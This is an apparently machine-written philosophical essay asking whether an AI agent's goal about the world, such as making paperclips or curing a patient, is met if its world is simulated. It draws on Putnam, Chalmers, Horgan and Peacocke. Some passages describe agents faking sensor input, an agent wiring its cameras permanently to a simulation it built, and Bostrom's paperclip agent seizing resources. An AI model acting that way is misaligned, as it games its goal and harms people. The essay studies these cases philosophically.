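# Whether an AI's Goal About the World Is Satisfied If Its World Is Simulated

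## What does it mean to ask whether a goal is satisfied in a simulation?

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to bring about some state of affairs, its goal. Most goals that people want to give an agent concern the world rather than the agent's sensors. But the agent has access to the world only through those sensors, and a computer simulation could in principle supply all of its observations. The simulation would keep track of objects and events and send the agent the observations they would cause. If an agent whose goal is to make paperclips makes what look like paperclips in a simulation, whether it has achieved its goal depends partly on what simulated objects are and partly on what the goal was about. Philosophers have argued over both points, mostly in connection with human beliefs.

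Two agents will serve as examples throughout. One runs a workshop, and its goal is that ten new paperclips exist, since paperclips that already exist would otherwise satisfy it from the start. The other manages treatment in a hospital, and its goal is that a particular patient recovers. This goal concerns a specific individual, while any ten new paperclips would satisfy the workshop agent's goal.

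Suppose a simulation generates everything the two agents observe. The workshop agent bends ten lengths of simulated wire. The hospital agent picks the right antibiotic, and the simulated patient's fever goes down.

### Satisfaction, belief and appearance

Three things usually occur together: the goal is satisfied, the agent believes that it is, and the agent's observations look as they would if it were. But they don't always, even outside a simulation. Suppose the hospital agent's patient moves to another clinic and recovers there, and nobody updates the record. The goal is satisfied, but the agent has no evidence of it and does not believe it. If a monitor sticks on a healthy reading while the patient gets worse, the agent has evidence that the goal is satisfied and believes that it is, but it is not. And if a workshop agent sees ten paperclips on its camera but knows that a technician has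 taped a photograph over the lens, its observations look as they would if its goal were satisfied, but the goal is not satisfied and the agent does not believe that it is.

Philosophers of mind make the same distinction for human desires. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) defends what it calls the standard view, that a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p is the case. On this view, feeling satisfied is neither necessary nor sufficient for a desire to be satisfied. Someone who wants a football team to win the World Cup gets what they want if the team wins, even if they never find out. Someone who wants chocolate cake and eats a perfect imitation while blindfolded feels satisfied but has not had what they wanted.

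A world model is an agent's internal representation of how its environment works, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. *Agents over Cartesian World Models* formalizes this by taking a standard model of decision-making under partial information, removing the reward, and adding internal states for the agent. The resulting model has a set *E* of environment states, a set *O* of observations, a set *I* of internal states and a set *A* of actions, with three functions (observe, orient, execute) that link them from one time step to the next. The ten paperclips belong to *E*, the camera image of them belongs to *O*, and the agent's belief that they exist belongs to *I*. The states of a running simulation would fit the definition of *E* as well as those of an unsimulated world.

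A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Whether simulation matters to the agent's goal depends largely on what the function takes as its input. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a simple example for a goal-seeking agent. Given the history of the agent's interactions so far, the function uses only the sequence of observations to return 1 at the step when the agent reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. The question about simulation hardly arises for such an agent, because the right observations count as success wherever they come from. The question does arise for agents whose goals concern *E*, though whether anyone can reliably build such an agent is a separate and difficult problem.

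The standard view also leaves open the content of p. Farokhi Kakesh describes a man, Jamie, who says he wants a Persian rug and receives one made to hang on a wall, when he wanted one for his living-room floor. His words are true of the gift, but his desire is unsatisfied. Farokhi Kakesh replies that the example doesn't refute the standard view, because the problem is in how we interpret the report of the desire. "Ten paperclips exist" is underspecified in much the same way. It doesn't specify whether simulated paperclips count, and the person who wrote it very likely never considered the question.

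### A simulated world is not a faked observation

The simulation question is easily confused with a more familiar one about agents that receive false data inside an ordinary world. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is by showing it examples through a webcam. If the AI learns a concept of the pixel patterns instead of the fruit that causes them, it may pursue its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about an AI that is meant to cure cancer and sees healthy patients only as pixels. *Environmental goals*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an agent that a human observer rewards for an apricot on a plate. The agent could fool the observer with an easily made fake, or put a screen in front of a sensor.

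In each of these examples, the thing the designers wanted is missing from a real plate or a real hospital bed. That is a failure whether or not simulated apricots are apricots.

*Model-based Utility Functions* describes the delusion box, a device that Ring and Orseau introduced. The environment sends an observation oₑ, a function d alters it, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). This kind of deception requires a possible mismatch between what the environment sent and what the agent received. A simulation need not contain one. The program computes where each paperclip is, and the agent's observations follow accurately from that. If a simulated paperclip rolls behind the simulated bench, the camera stops showing it, but the agent can go and find it there. In a faked video feed, there is no paperclip behind the bench, and the agent would see one there only if the faker drew it.

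Deception can also happen inside a simulation. If someone rigs the simulated monitor, or stages the recovery with a simulated actor in the simulated bed, the hospital agent has failed for the same reason it would outside a simulation.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that someone living unawares on a stage set is more deceived than a lifelong inhabitant of a complete simulation, which reverses the usual ranking. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, compares the film *The Matrix*, in which a computer generates the characters' whole perceived world, with *The Truman Show*, whose hero doesn't know that he lives on a television set among actors. Truman is right about the tables and chairs in front of him but badly wrong about nearly everything beyond the set. Chalmers argues that the simulation's inhabitant is mostly right about things both near and far. His argument depends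 on a contested view of what simulated objects are, but the comparison does show that the two predicaments differ in kind.

Chalmers also describes simulations that compute only the subject's surroundings and extend them as the subject moves. Suppose such a program simulates one hospital ward and stops computing the patient at the moment of discharge. The hospital agent's belief that the patient is now well at home would be false, because neither the home nor the patient would exist. How far the inhabitants of a simulation are deceived therefore depends on how much of their world it computes. The cases below assume that the simulation computes the paperclips or the patient in full and continues to do so.

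### Three readings of a goal

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. For example, "paperclip", as most people use it, refers to paperclips. Many philosophers think the speaker's mind alone does not settle what a word refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes semantic externalism as the view that facts about a person's physical or social environment help determine what the person's words refer to. On this view, two speakers in exactly the same internal state could refer to different things because their surroundings differ.

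The quick argument for pessimism is that if an AI is in a simulation, there are no paperclips there, so its goal is unmet. This assumes that the goal has the same content whether or not the AI is in a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the matching assumption in sceptical arguments about knowledge, that a belief would have the same content whether or not the sceptical scenario holds. Externalists reply that nothing guarantees this. If they are right about beliefs, it is hard to see why goals would be different, since they have the same sort of content.

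So the goal could be about more than one thing. On the surrounding-world reading, it is about whatever world regularly causes the agent's observations, simulated or not. Chalmers considers a subject whose experiences have no cause and are orderly only by coincidence, and concludes that such a subject has no external world to be right about. An agent in that condition would have no surrounding world either, so nothing could satisfy its goal on this reading.

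On the origin-world reading, an agent's goal is about the world in which its concepts got their reference, even if somebody later moves the agent to another world. Similarly, a sailor's hope that his house is still standing is about his house at home, however many years he spends abroad.

On the base-reality reading, the goal is only about base reality, the world (if there is one) that is not a simulation running inside another world. Nothing that happens in a simulation can satisfy such a goal, no matter how detailed the simulation is or how long the agent has been in it.

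### Three cases, and what each reading implies

The readings come apart only when we say how the agent and the simulation are related.

An agent in a lifelong simulation has been inside it since it first had concepts, so every paperclip it ever learned from was simulated. Chalmers has this situation in mind in *The Simulation Hypothesis* when he claims that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real.

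The agent may instead have learned its concepts outside and entered the simulation later, perhaps without noticing. Philosophers treat this case separately. Chalmers holds that someone who was connected to a simulation only yesterday and believes they are in a Las Vegas casino is mistaken, because their idea of Las Vegas still refers to the city outside the simulation. Hilary Putnam argues that I have not always been a brain in a vat, but Thorpe, in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, reports a common opinion that this argument cannot rule out my having been put in one recently.

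The agent may also build the simulation itself. The workshop agent, finding wire expensive, writes a program that simulates ten paperclips on a bench. In this case, it knows the paperclips are simulated. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that people watching a film update their models of make-believe worlds but not their model of the real world, and that the two kinds of model play very different roles in motivating them. An agent that worked this way would treat its ten simulated paperclips as make-believe. But it could also connect its cameras to the program permanently, so that it never observes the workshop again.

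The table gives the verdict on simulated success: whether ten simulated paperclips, or the recovery of a simulated patient, satisfy the goal.

| | Lifelong simulation | Moved in after learning its concepts | Simulation the agent built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding-world reading | Satisfied | Satisfied, once the simulation regularly causes its observations | Not satisfied while it still observes the outside world; arguably satisfied if it connects its sensors to the simulation for good |
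| Origin-world reading | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Base-reality reading | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

The base-reality and origin-world readings differ only in the lifelong case, where the agent has always lived in a simulation. Choosing between the origin-world and surrounding-world readings requires considering agents that have changed worlds, whether they moved themselves or someone else moved them.

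On the surrounding-world reading, the entry for a self-built simulation is awkward. Taken literally, this reading lets the agent reach its goal merely by changing which world surrounds it. An agent considering this plan beforehand might judge it by the world that surrounds it at that moment, where no wire has been bent, and reject it. That depends on whether the world its goal refers to changes when its sensors are connected to the simulation, which the definition alone does not settle.

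Every "satisfied" in the table also depends on the assumption that the word "paperclip" could refer to simulated objects. The philosopher Terry Horgan rejects this assumption. According to Chalmers, Horgan holds that a brain that receives all its input from a simulation has systematically false beliefs about its world. Christopher Peacocke argues on other grounds that simulated objects are not real. If either is right, even an agent with a goal about its surrounding world may have made no paperclips.

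### Why the answer matters for AI risk

A person who wants ten paperclips can ignore these questions, but a powerful agent with the same goal might not. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* summarizes an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that once an agent whose only goal is ten paperclips has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there really are ten than by stopping. Bostrom worries that such an agent could redirect most available resources to its own infrastructure, at humanity's expense.

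The kind of doubt that remains depends on how the goal is read. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1 per cent to being in a simulation, and that the simulation, if there is one, is faithful. On the surrounding-world reading, the agent can recount the paperclips, weigh them and install a second camera, and its confidence that the goal is satisfied can rise from 99 per cent to 99.9 and beyond. On the base-reality reading, its confidence cannot exceed 99 per cent, because each check would come out the same way in a faithful simulation as in base reality and so leaves the 1 per cent unchanged.

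Testing for the simulation itself might work better. One commenter under *Superintelligence 12* proposes setting up two facing mirrors, arguing that simulated light rays stop after a finite number of reflections. Another replies that the test works only if the AI knows what real-world physics to expect. An agent that has spent its whole life in a simulation has never seen any other physics, so it would have nothing to compare the result with. It could keep looking for the answer indefinitely, and whether it would depends on how its utility function treats that last 1 per cent.

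## What do an agent's words refer to if its world has always been simulated?

An agent that has always lived in a simulation can reach its goal there only if its word "paperclip" refers to something in the simulation. The usual argument that it does comes from Hilary Putnam and starts with an example about water.

### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that another liquid replaces water everywhere. This liquid looks like water at ordinary temperatures and pressures but has a very different molecular structure, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart Toscar, who is in the same internal state, lives on Twin Earth. Neither knows the chemistry of the liquid he drinks. Putnam judges that if Oscar points at a glass and says "That is water", he speaks truly only if the glass contains H₂O, whereas Toscar speaks truly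 with the same words only if his glass contains XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Putnam thought this already held in 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of.

Putnam's explanation is that people in effect define "water" by pointing. The word applies to the liquid in a glass if it is the same liquid as most of what they and other speakers have called "water". Which liquid that is depends on their surroundings, regardless of what they know about the liquid. Semantic internalism is the view that a speaker's internal states entirely determine what their words are true of. Anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict must reject this view and accept semantic externalism, because Oscar and Toscar are in the same internal state but their words are true of different things.

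Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the point applies to thoughts as well as words. When we take a speaker's words at face value, we also credit the speaker with the thought those words express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* treats externalism as a view about the contents of beliefs, intentions and other attitudes. If Oscar intends to fetch some water and somebody hands him a glass of XYZ, he has not got what he intended to get. If an agent's goal has content in the way an intention does, the agent's surroundings help determine what would satisfy it.

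### Putnam's argument about brains in vats

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam describes a universe that contains only brains in vats and the automatic machinery that tends them. A computer has always given the brains the experiences of ordinary life, and nobody built the machinery. Putnam leaves out the mad scientist who appears in most versions of the story because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* points out, a brain could borrow the word "tree" from a scientist who had seen trees, and its word would then refer to real trees. His argument applies directly only to an agent that got no words from outside. An AI in a simulation is unlikely to be that isolated, because people would have written its program and might have taught it their words.

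Putnam first argues that no word, picture or mental image refers to anything by itself. Ludwig (1992) reviews his examples in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*. An ant crawling on a beach happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but it has not drawn Churchill. On a planet without trees, someone finds a sheet of paper with spilled paint that looks like a picture of a tree, and forms a mental image of it. That person is not thinking about trees. A computer with no sensors or limbs might converse fluently about the scenery of New England. Its conversation would not change if apples ceased to exist, and Putnam denies that it refers to apples.

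In each of these cases, the causal connection to the thing is missing. Putnam concludes that a term can refer to a kind of thing only if its use is suitably causally connected to that kind, which philosophers call the causal constraint. *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, by Thorpe and Wright, gives the following first-person version of the argument about vats, with the causal constraint written out as a separate premise.

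1. A term refers to a kind of thing only if its use is suitably causally connected to that kind.
2. If I had always been a brain in a vat of Putnam's sort, my term "brain in a vat" would have no suitable causal connection to brains in vats.
3. So if I had always been such a brain, my term "brain in a vat" would not refer to brains in vats.
4. My term "brain in a vat" does refer to brains in vats.
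5. So I have not always been such a brain.

Premise 2 needs the word "suitable" because a brain in a vat does help to cause every word it thinks, including "brain". But it helps to cause "tree" and "Tuesday" just as much, so this connection can't be what makes "brain" refer to brains.

Putnam used the conclusion to reply to scepticism about the external world, but step 3 matters more for the workshop agent. If an agent has spent its whole life isolated in a simulation, no unsimulated paperclip has ever had anything to do with how it uses the word "paperclip". By the same reasoning, its word does not refer to unsimulated paperclips. Someone who says that the agent wanted unsimulated paperclips and got only simulated ones has misdescribed what it wanted.

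### What "tree" could refer to in the vat

Putnam mentions three things that "tree" might refer to when a brain in a vat uses it: items in the brain's experience ("trees in the image"), the electronic signals that cause tree experiences, or the features of the program that cause those signals. With any of these referents, "There is a tree in front of me" is ordinarily true when the brain seems to be standing in front of a tree. In other cases, whether the sentence is true can depend on which referent is correct, and this matters a great deal to an agent with a goal.

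| What the term refers to | "There is a tree in front of me" is true when | "Ten new paperclips exist" is true when |
|---|---|---|
| Items in experience | The speaker has the experience of a tree in front of it | The agent has the right ten paperclip observations |
| Electronic signals | The computer is sending the signals that cause that experience | The computer is sending ten new sets of paperclip signals |
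| Program features | The program contains the feature that causes those signals | The program contains ten new features of the kind that cause paperclip observations |
| Nothing | Never | Never |

If "paperclip" refers to items in experience, the agent's goal is about its own observations, and a simulated photograph of paperclips taped over the simulated camera would satisfy it. If the word refers to signals, a paperclip that rolls behind the simulated bench stops existing when the computer stops sending its signals, unless we also count the signals the computer would send if the agent went to look. If the word refers to features of the program, the paperclip still exists when nobody is observing it, because the program keeps track of it. Bending ten lengths of simulated wire then produces ten new features of the right kind, which satisfies the goal. The hospital agent's goal works similarly,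 except that the patient's name refers to the particular structure in the program that the agent has been dealing with all along, and that structure has to change in the right way.

Ludwig argues that if the brains refer to anything, and reference is not magic, then something must explain why "tree" refers to one thing and not another. He thinks the explanation has to be whatever regularly causes a brain to think "tree" about its immediate surroundings, and he takes this to be implicit in Putnam's reasoning. It follows that most of a brain's everyday thoughts are true, provided its environment is fairly stable. Its word "tree" refers to whatever usually makes it think "There's a tree", so when it thinks this, a tree in its sense of the word is usually there.

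This doesn't settle whether the agent's words refer to signals or to program features, since both regularly cause the thought. But the same choice arises outside the vat. Light travels from a tree to the eye whenever someone sees the tree, and nobody concludes that "tree" refers to light. It seems arbitrary to pass over the intermediate cause in our case but not in the agent's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson favoured the electronic signals. His principle of charity tells an interpreter to prefer readings on which a speaker's sentences mostly come out true, and he did not want those sentences to be about experiences. Charity arguably supports program features better. The workshop agent will often say things like "One of them is behind the bench" when it is receiving no signals from the hidden object, so signals don't make the sentence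 true.

### The term might refer to nothing

The numbered argument does not establish any entry in the table, because the causal constraint is only a necessary condition on reference. The constraint can rule out candidates but cannot show that any remaining candidate is the referent. Kallestrup (2016), in *Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism*, reads Putnam as holding that a word represents something only if the speaker intends to represent it and the right causal connections are in place. Putnam does not consider whether meeting both conditions is enough.

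Thorpe and Wright complain that Putnam said very little about which causal connections give a thought its content, and that later work has added little. They take seriously the possibility that a brain in a vat could not have thoughts with truth conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strong, because the brain would surely mean something by "There is a tree in front of me". This appeal to intuition may be weaker for a machine than for a brain that we have already agreed to call conscious.

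If "paperclip" refers to nothing in this way, the agent's goal has no satisfaction condition, so no change to the simulation or to anything outside it would count as success. This differs from an unmet goal, which someone could in principle satisfy by changing the world. The agent might still bend wire and count the results exactly as before.

How likely this is depends partly on what kind of externalism is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two. On a presuppositional theory, speakers who use a natural kind term presuppose that the things they apply it to share some structure. If those things don't, the term is true of nothing, and a sentence containing it expresses no thought. On a holistic theory, speakers can be wrong about almost anything without their words losing their reference. Putnam argued that if the animals we call cats turned out to be automata, we could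 conclude that cats are automata rather than that there are no cats. He thought a term like "pencil" could also keep its reference after a similar discovery.

On the holistic theory, an agent could discover that paperclips are features of a program. Even on the presuppositional theory, "paperclip" may be less likely than "water" to fail to refer, since paperclips can be steel or plastic and mostly share a shape and a use.

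### Whether the argument needs externalism

Philosophers usually present Putnam's argument as an application of semantic externalism, but Kallestrup objects that it needs only the causal constraint, which some internalists accept. John Searle appears to be one of them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others are causal descriptivists, who think a word refers to whatever fits a description that mentions causes. For "paperclip", the description might be "the kind of thing that usually causes observations like these". Kallestrup argues that the content of such a description does not depend on the speaker's environment in the way externalists claim. A simulated agent and an unsimulated one could both have the same description in mind, but it would pick out program features for the first and bent wire for the second.

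If Kallestrup is right, someone unpersuaded by the Twin Earth thought experiment can still accept steps 1 to 3. Thorpe and Wright agree that the argument requires no particular causal theory of reference, although they then assume some form of externalism.

Putnam's proof works as long as the vat brain's term doesn't refer to brains in vats, whatever else it refers to, if anything. But the workshop agent's goal is satisfied only if its term refers to something and there are ten new things of that kind. Causal descriptivism can supply a referent, which the bare constraint cannot, but what the term refers to then depends on the details of the description. If the agent means "the kind of thing that usually causes these observations", program features fit. If it means "the kind of metal object that usually causes these observations", they fit only if its word "metal" also refers to something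 in the program. If the agent understood "metal" in a way that excluded this, nothing in the simulation would satisfy its goal.

### Knowing which language one speaks

Anthony Brueckner raised the best-known objection to Putnam's proof in 1986. He supposes that in vat-English, the language of the brains, "I am a brain in a vat" is true if and only if the speaker has experiences as of being a brain in a vat. The brains never have such experiences, because the computer gives them the experiences of embodied people. So the sentence is false in vat-English. It is also false when someone who is not a brain in a vat says it in English. So the sentence is false whichever of the two languages I speak.

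Even if I know that the sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, I have to know what it means before I can conclude that I am not a brain in a vat. Brueckner argues that I cannot know this without first knowing that I speak English and not vat-English. He compares me to someone who has it on good authority that the sentence "Omega is not a regular cardinal" is true but doesn't understand it, and so doesn't learn anything about cardinal numbers. *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the same subject, concludes that Brueckner's reconstruction either proves something irrelevant or assumes what it is meant to prove.

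Ludwig replies that Brueckner has assumed, without argument, that if causes fix the meanings of my words, I must investigate those causes to learn what I mean. People don't find out what they mean by "desk" by checking what causes them to say it. Sceptics about the external world don't normally question that we know what we mean either, and someone who didn't know what they meant couldn't begin an inquiry. Thorpe and Wright add that a brain in a vat could go through an argument in the same words, but it would be a different argument, because the brain has no concept of a brain in a vat. They compare the verdict on the charge of question-begging to the Scottish verdict "not proven". Their defence depends on assuming that being in a vat would change which thoughts the brain has but not take away its ability to think.

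If Brueckner's objection succeeds, the workshop agent would lose a proof that it is not in a simulation, but the claim about goals would be weakened much less. The agent can say "My goal is satisfied if and only if ten new paperclips exist" and be right whether it speaks English or vat-English. It doesn't need to know which language it speaks to reach its goal, just as Oscar did not need to know any chemistry to drink water.

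Thomas Nagel, responding to Putnam, grants that a brain in a vat cannot think that it is one, but replies that the sceptic can restate the worry: perhaps I lack the concepts I would need to think the truth about my situation. Similarly, an agent whose world has always been simulated may be unable to want unsimulated paperclips. If so, it cannot have the goal that the base-reality reading attributes to it, which concerns only the unsimulated world.

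There may be a way round this. Thorpe and Wright discuss a more abstract sceptical scenario, in which a person's experiences all fit their empirical beliefs, but those beliefs are all false. A brain in a vat could arguably understand this scenario, because it has experiences and beliefs. An agent could perhaps build a goal about base reality from similarly abstract concepts, such as that base reality should contain things that play the role there that paperclips play in the agent's world. But that goal is far more elaborate than the one its designers gave it.

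### Ludwig's own objection

Ludwig defends Putnam against Brueckner but thinks Putnam's case for the causal theory of reference fails for another reason. On this theory, as Ludwig uses the term, causal relations to the environment determine the contents of our thoughts. Putnam's examples require two thinkers whose thoughts seem exactly alike from the inside but have different contents. When I think "There's a tree", my thought is about a tree, while the vat brain's thought, which seems just the same, is about some feature of a program. Ludwig argues that if I have any basis for knowing what I am thinking, it is how the thought seems from the inside. Since the thought would seem the same in both cases, I could not know whether my own thoughts are about trees or about program features.

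Ludwig considers it absurd to conclude that we don't know what we think. Putnam could avoid this conclusion by saying that thoughts with different contents always seem different from the inside. But then he could not describe the examples that were meant to support his theory, so his argument for it would fail.

Thorpe and Wright, answering a different worry, distinguish knowing what one is thinking from being able to tell that thought apart from others, which weakens the first half of this dilemma. A witness may be able to recognize a robber in the street but not pick him out from a row of similar-looking men. Similarly, an eighteenth-century chemist can know he is thinking that water flows in the Thames without being able to tell whether this is the same thought as one about H₂O. If knowing what one thinks does not require telling the thought apart from every alternative, then a thought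 could seem the same from the inside in the vat and outside it, and both thinkers could still know what they are thinking.

Ludwig would presumably answer that the victim at least saw the robber's face, whereas nothing in my experience favours trees over program features. But he does not claim to have refuted the causal theory. He criticizes only Putnam's argument in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, although he believes Putnam's other arguments fail too. A case for the theory based on Twin Earth would need a separate reply.

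### Internalism about content

Some philosophers reject Putnam's starting point. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that a pervasive kind of mental content depends only on phenomenology, on what it is like to have an experience or a thought. Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, and a brain in a vat has exactly the same experience. On their view, each experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the subject and it is crooked. The brain has no picture in front of it, so its experience is inaccurate, and seeming to check the picture with a level would only give it more experiences of the same sort. On this view, the workshop agent's belief that ten new paperclips exist is also false, because there are no such paperclips, and its goal is unmet however long it has lived in the simulation.

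Horgan and Tienson allow a second way of thinking about truth conditions, on which these depend partly on the particular objects around the subject. When you and your duplicate look at two different pictures, the accuracy of each experience depends on a different picture. Loar, another internalist, also separates content from reference. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he holds that an isolated brain could share the intentional features of his own states, by which he does not mean their references. So an internalist of this kind can agree with Putnam that the agent's word does not refer to unsimulated paperclips. The two would still disagree about whether the goal depends on the word's reference or on the content that the agent shares with its unsimulated duplicate.

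It is also unclear whether machines have phenomenal content. Horgan and Tienson identify it by examining human experience, and they hold that it exists because of what that experience is like. If the workshop agent has no experiences, it has no phenomenal content, and their theory gives no reason to think that its goal requires an unsimulated paperclip. An internalist would then need another account of how the agent's internal states determine what its goal is about.

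Even if the agent is conscious, its goal is unmet only if nothing in the running program is a paperclip. Horgan and Tienson's argument needs a similar premise. They require a picture in front of the subject for the experience to be accurate, so the brain's experience is inaccurate only if nothing in the program is a picture. Chalmers rejects the premise that the program contains no such objects, because he thinks physical theories describe patterns of relations and causal roles, which a program could realize.

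## Is a simulated paperclip a paperclip?

If something in a lifelong simulation regularly causes the workshop agent to think "paperclip", that alone does not show that the word refers to anything. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers gives the example of "phlogiston", early chemists' word for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The word does not refer to the real chemical process that caused them to use it. Chalmers therefore argues directly that a lifelong simulation contains trees and tables, then draws conclusions about reference from that.

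### A world made of bits

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers thinks that people who accept that they have always lived in a simulation should believe that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, that computational processes underlie its physics, and that their own minds lie outside physical space but interact with it. None of this implies that there are no tables. Many religious people already believe in such a creator, and Descartes held something like the claim about minds. A few scientists have proposed that there is a level of bits beneath quarks and electrons. If they are right, electrons are made of something more basic but still exist, just as molecules do.

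The claim about minds fits a workshop agent whose program runs outside the simulated workshop and receives input from simulated cameras. If the simulation also produces the agent's mind, Chalmers drops that claim and keeps the rest of the argument. His book *Reality+* (2022) uses this shorter version. *Précis of Reality+* argues that if we are in a simulation, then someone created our world and its physics consists of bits, and that if this is so, most of our ordinary beliefs are true. It concludes that if we are in a simulation, most of our ordinary beliefs are true.

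Chalmers rejects the objection that a simulation of physics contains bits but no electrons. A computation detailed enough to simulate our physics must have an element for every particle, and these elements must change as the particles do. He argues that any computation this rich could turn out to underlie real physics, and that if it could, it does not matter what carries it out or whether anyone intended it as a simulation. If physicists found bits beneath electrons, and then found something else beneath the bits, they would not conclude that electrons had never existed.

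He adds the condition that the computation must be connected to someone's experiences in the right way. He says a simulation with nobody connected to it is "simply a simulation".

### Roles and structure

Chalmers argues that a simulation contains photons as well as bits. On his account, photons are whatever plays the photon role, meaning whatever does what physics says photons do. In a simulation, digital entities do those things, so if we are in one, photons are digital entities. We could describe a paperclip role in the same way. The workshop agent's paperclips are the things that it bends from wire, that slide over sheets of paper and hold them together, and that look like small loops on its camera. If the agent lives in a simulation, digital entities play this role.

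The third argument in *Reality+* concerns whole theories. It compares an unsimulated universe like ours with a simulation of that universe:

1. Our physical theories are structural theories.
2. If we are in the unsimulated universe, our physical theories are true.
3. The simulated universe has the same structure as the unsimulated one.
4. So if we are in the simulated universe, our physical theories are true.

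The first premise is structuralism, the view that physical theories describe a pattern of relations and causal roles, so whatever realizes the pattern makes them true. On this view, physics describes how charged particles affect one another but not what charge is in itself.

The third premise depends on what it takes for a machine to carry out a computation. Chalmers holds that the machine's states must correspond to the computation's states and cause one another in the corresponding pattern. The pattern includes what would have happened if things had gone differently. In a simulation, for example, the wire would have bent further if the agent had pulled harder. A recording of the agent at work lacks this pattern, because changing one frame would not alter the next.

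These arguments apply best to a complete simulation. If a program tracked tables and paperclips but no atoms, Chalmers would say that its inhabitants were right about the tables and wrong about the atoms. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, notes that if a program models a table only as a rigid body, nothing determines whether the table is wood or plastic. A paperclip that is neither steel nor plastic might still hold paper, but only if the program computes its grip. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, argues that virtual reality and games always implement only some features of what they copy. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, complains that defenders of the simulation hypothesis can meet almost any objection by imagining a more sophisticated simulation, whether or not anyone could build it. These points don't refute Chalmers's conditional claim about complete simulations,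 but they make it a poor guide to the simulations that people actually run.

### Horgan's objection about space

A paperclip's wire is bent into loops close enough together to grip paper, but nothing inside a computer simulating the paperclip needs to have that shape. According to Chalmers, Horgan thinks that our experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that a brain in a vat wrongly attributes these properties to the things around it. Horgan would probably reject structuralism on the ground that physical theories also make claims about these spatial properties.

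Chalmers agrees that if we were in a simulation, our experience would be false in one respect. He says our experience has "Edenic" content, named after the garden of Eden. It presents an apple as having a simple, primitive redness, and it presents objects as located in one absolute, Euclidean space that contains everything. Nothing in a simulation has that redness or such a location, but science gives us good reason to think that nothing outside a simulation does either. Space in modern physics is non-Euclidean and relative to a frame of reference, and it may not be fundamental. Yet apples are still red, and Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. Chalmers concludes that ordinary beliefs are about whatever properties play the roles of colour and space, and digital properties could play those roles.

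If a paperclip had to have its shape in Edenic space, nobody would ever have made one. The workshop agent would then be unable to achieve its goal, whether or not it was in a simulation.

Horgan accepts this account for colour but not for space, because he thinks actual space is Edenic. He also thinks that even non-Edenic space must meet certain constraints. One is that the objects we perceive must have the properties in question, and he holds that we perceive no genuine objects in a simulation. Chalmers replies that we do perceive genuine digital objects. He has already argued for this at length, so the constraint gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

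A less ambitious version of the objection may be harder to answer. Distance in relativity is still a geometrical notion, whereas the distance between two simulated paperclips might be only a difference between stored numbers. Someone could say that relativistic distance is close enough to what we meant by "distance" to count as distance, but that the numerical difference is not. Chalmers could reply that the surface properties that make apples look red are nothing like the redness in our experience, and we call them red anyway.

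Chalmers also cites thought experiments by his student Brad Thompson. On Doubled Earth, people use "one metre" for what we call two metres, and in El Greco World they use "square" for what we call rectangles. If these cases are possible, what a spatial word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings, as it does with "water".

### Peacocke's objection about circularity

Christopher Peacocke doubts that anyone can specify the space role without already mentioning space. Chalmers gives the role three parts: things change location continuously as they move, nearby things interact more than distant ones, and a thing at a certain distance tends to cause an experience of something at that distance. Peacocke thinks motion and interaction are not enough to identify space. The part about experience might be enough, but he thinks we can explain what a spatial experience is only in terms of space,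 which would make the account circular.

To show that motion and interaction are not enough to make something a dimension of space, Peacocke describes a world with two spatial dimensions in which sounds occur. A sound in this world affects only other sounds close to it in pitch, and it can move up and down in pitch as well as across the plane. Pitch therefore meets the conditions for motion and interaction, but Peacocke says it obviously isn't a dimension of space.

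Chalmers answers the charge of circularity by saying that spatial experiences are relations to Edenic space, while the space role is meant to identify only non-Edenic space. He thinks that even without this distinction, we can recognize which of our experiences are spatial before we know the nature of space. If we were in a simulation, we could then discover that digital properties cause those experiences.

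He answers the pitch example by supposing that pitch turns out to be one of our own world's three dimensions, with all our experiences unchanged. He thinks we would then say that pitch partly constitutes space, not that space has only two dimensions. He is less confident about a version in which pitch plays no part in spatial perception, and allows that there may then be grounds for denying that pitch is spatial.

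This concession matters if the workshop agent is not conscious. The role as Chalmers states it would then lose its perceptual part, leaving only the two parts that Peacocke thinks are inadequate. Chalmers's earlier condition that someone's experiences must be connected to the computation would fail too. Chalmers wants to know whether an account of space could do without experience, partly because physicists would prefer such an account. For an AI, an obvious substitute is whatever regularly causes its vision system to register something as thirty centimetres away. But Peacocke could then ask what makes the vision system's output represent distance.

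### Virtual objects as fictions

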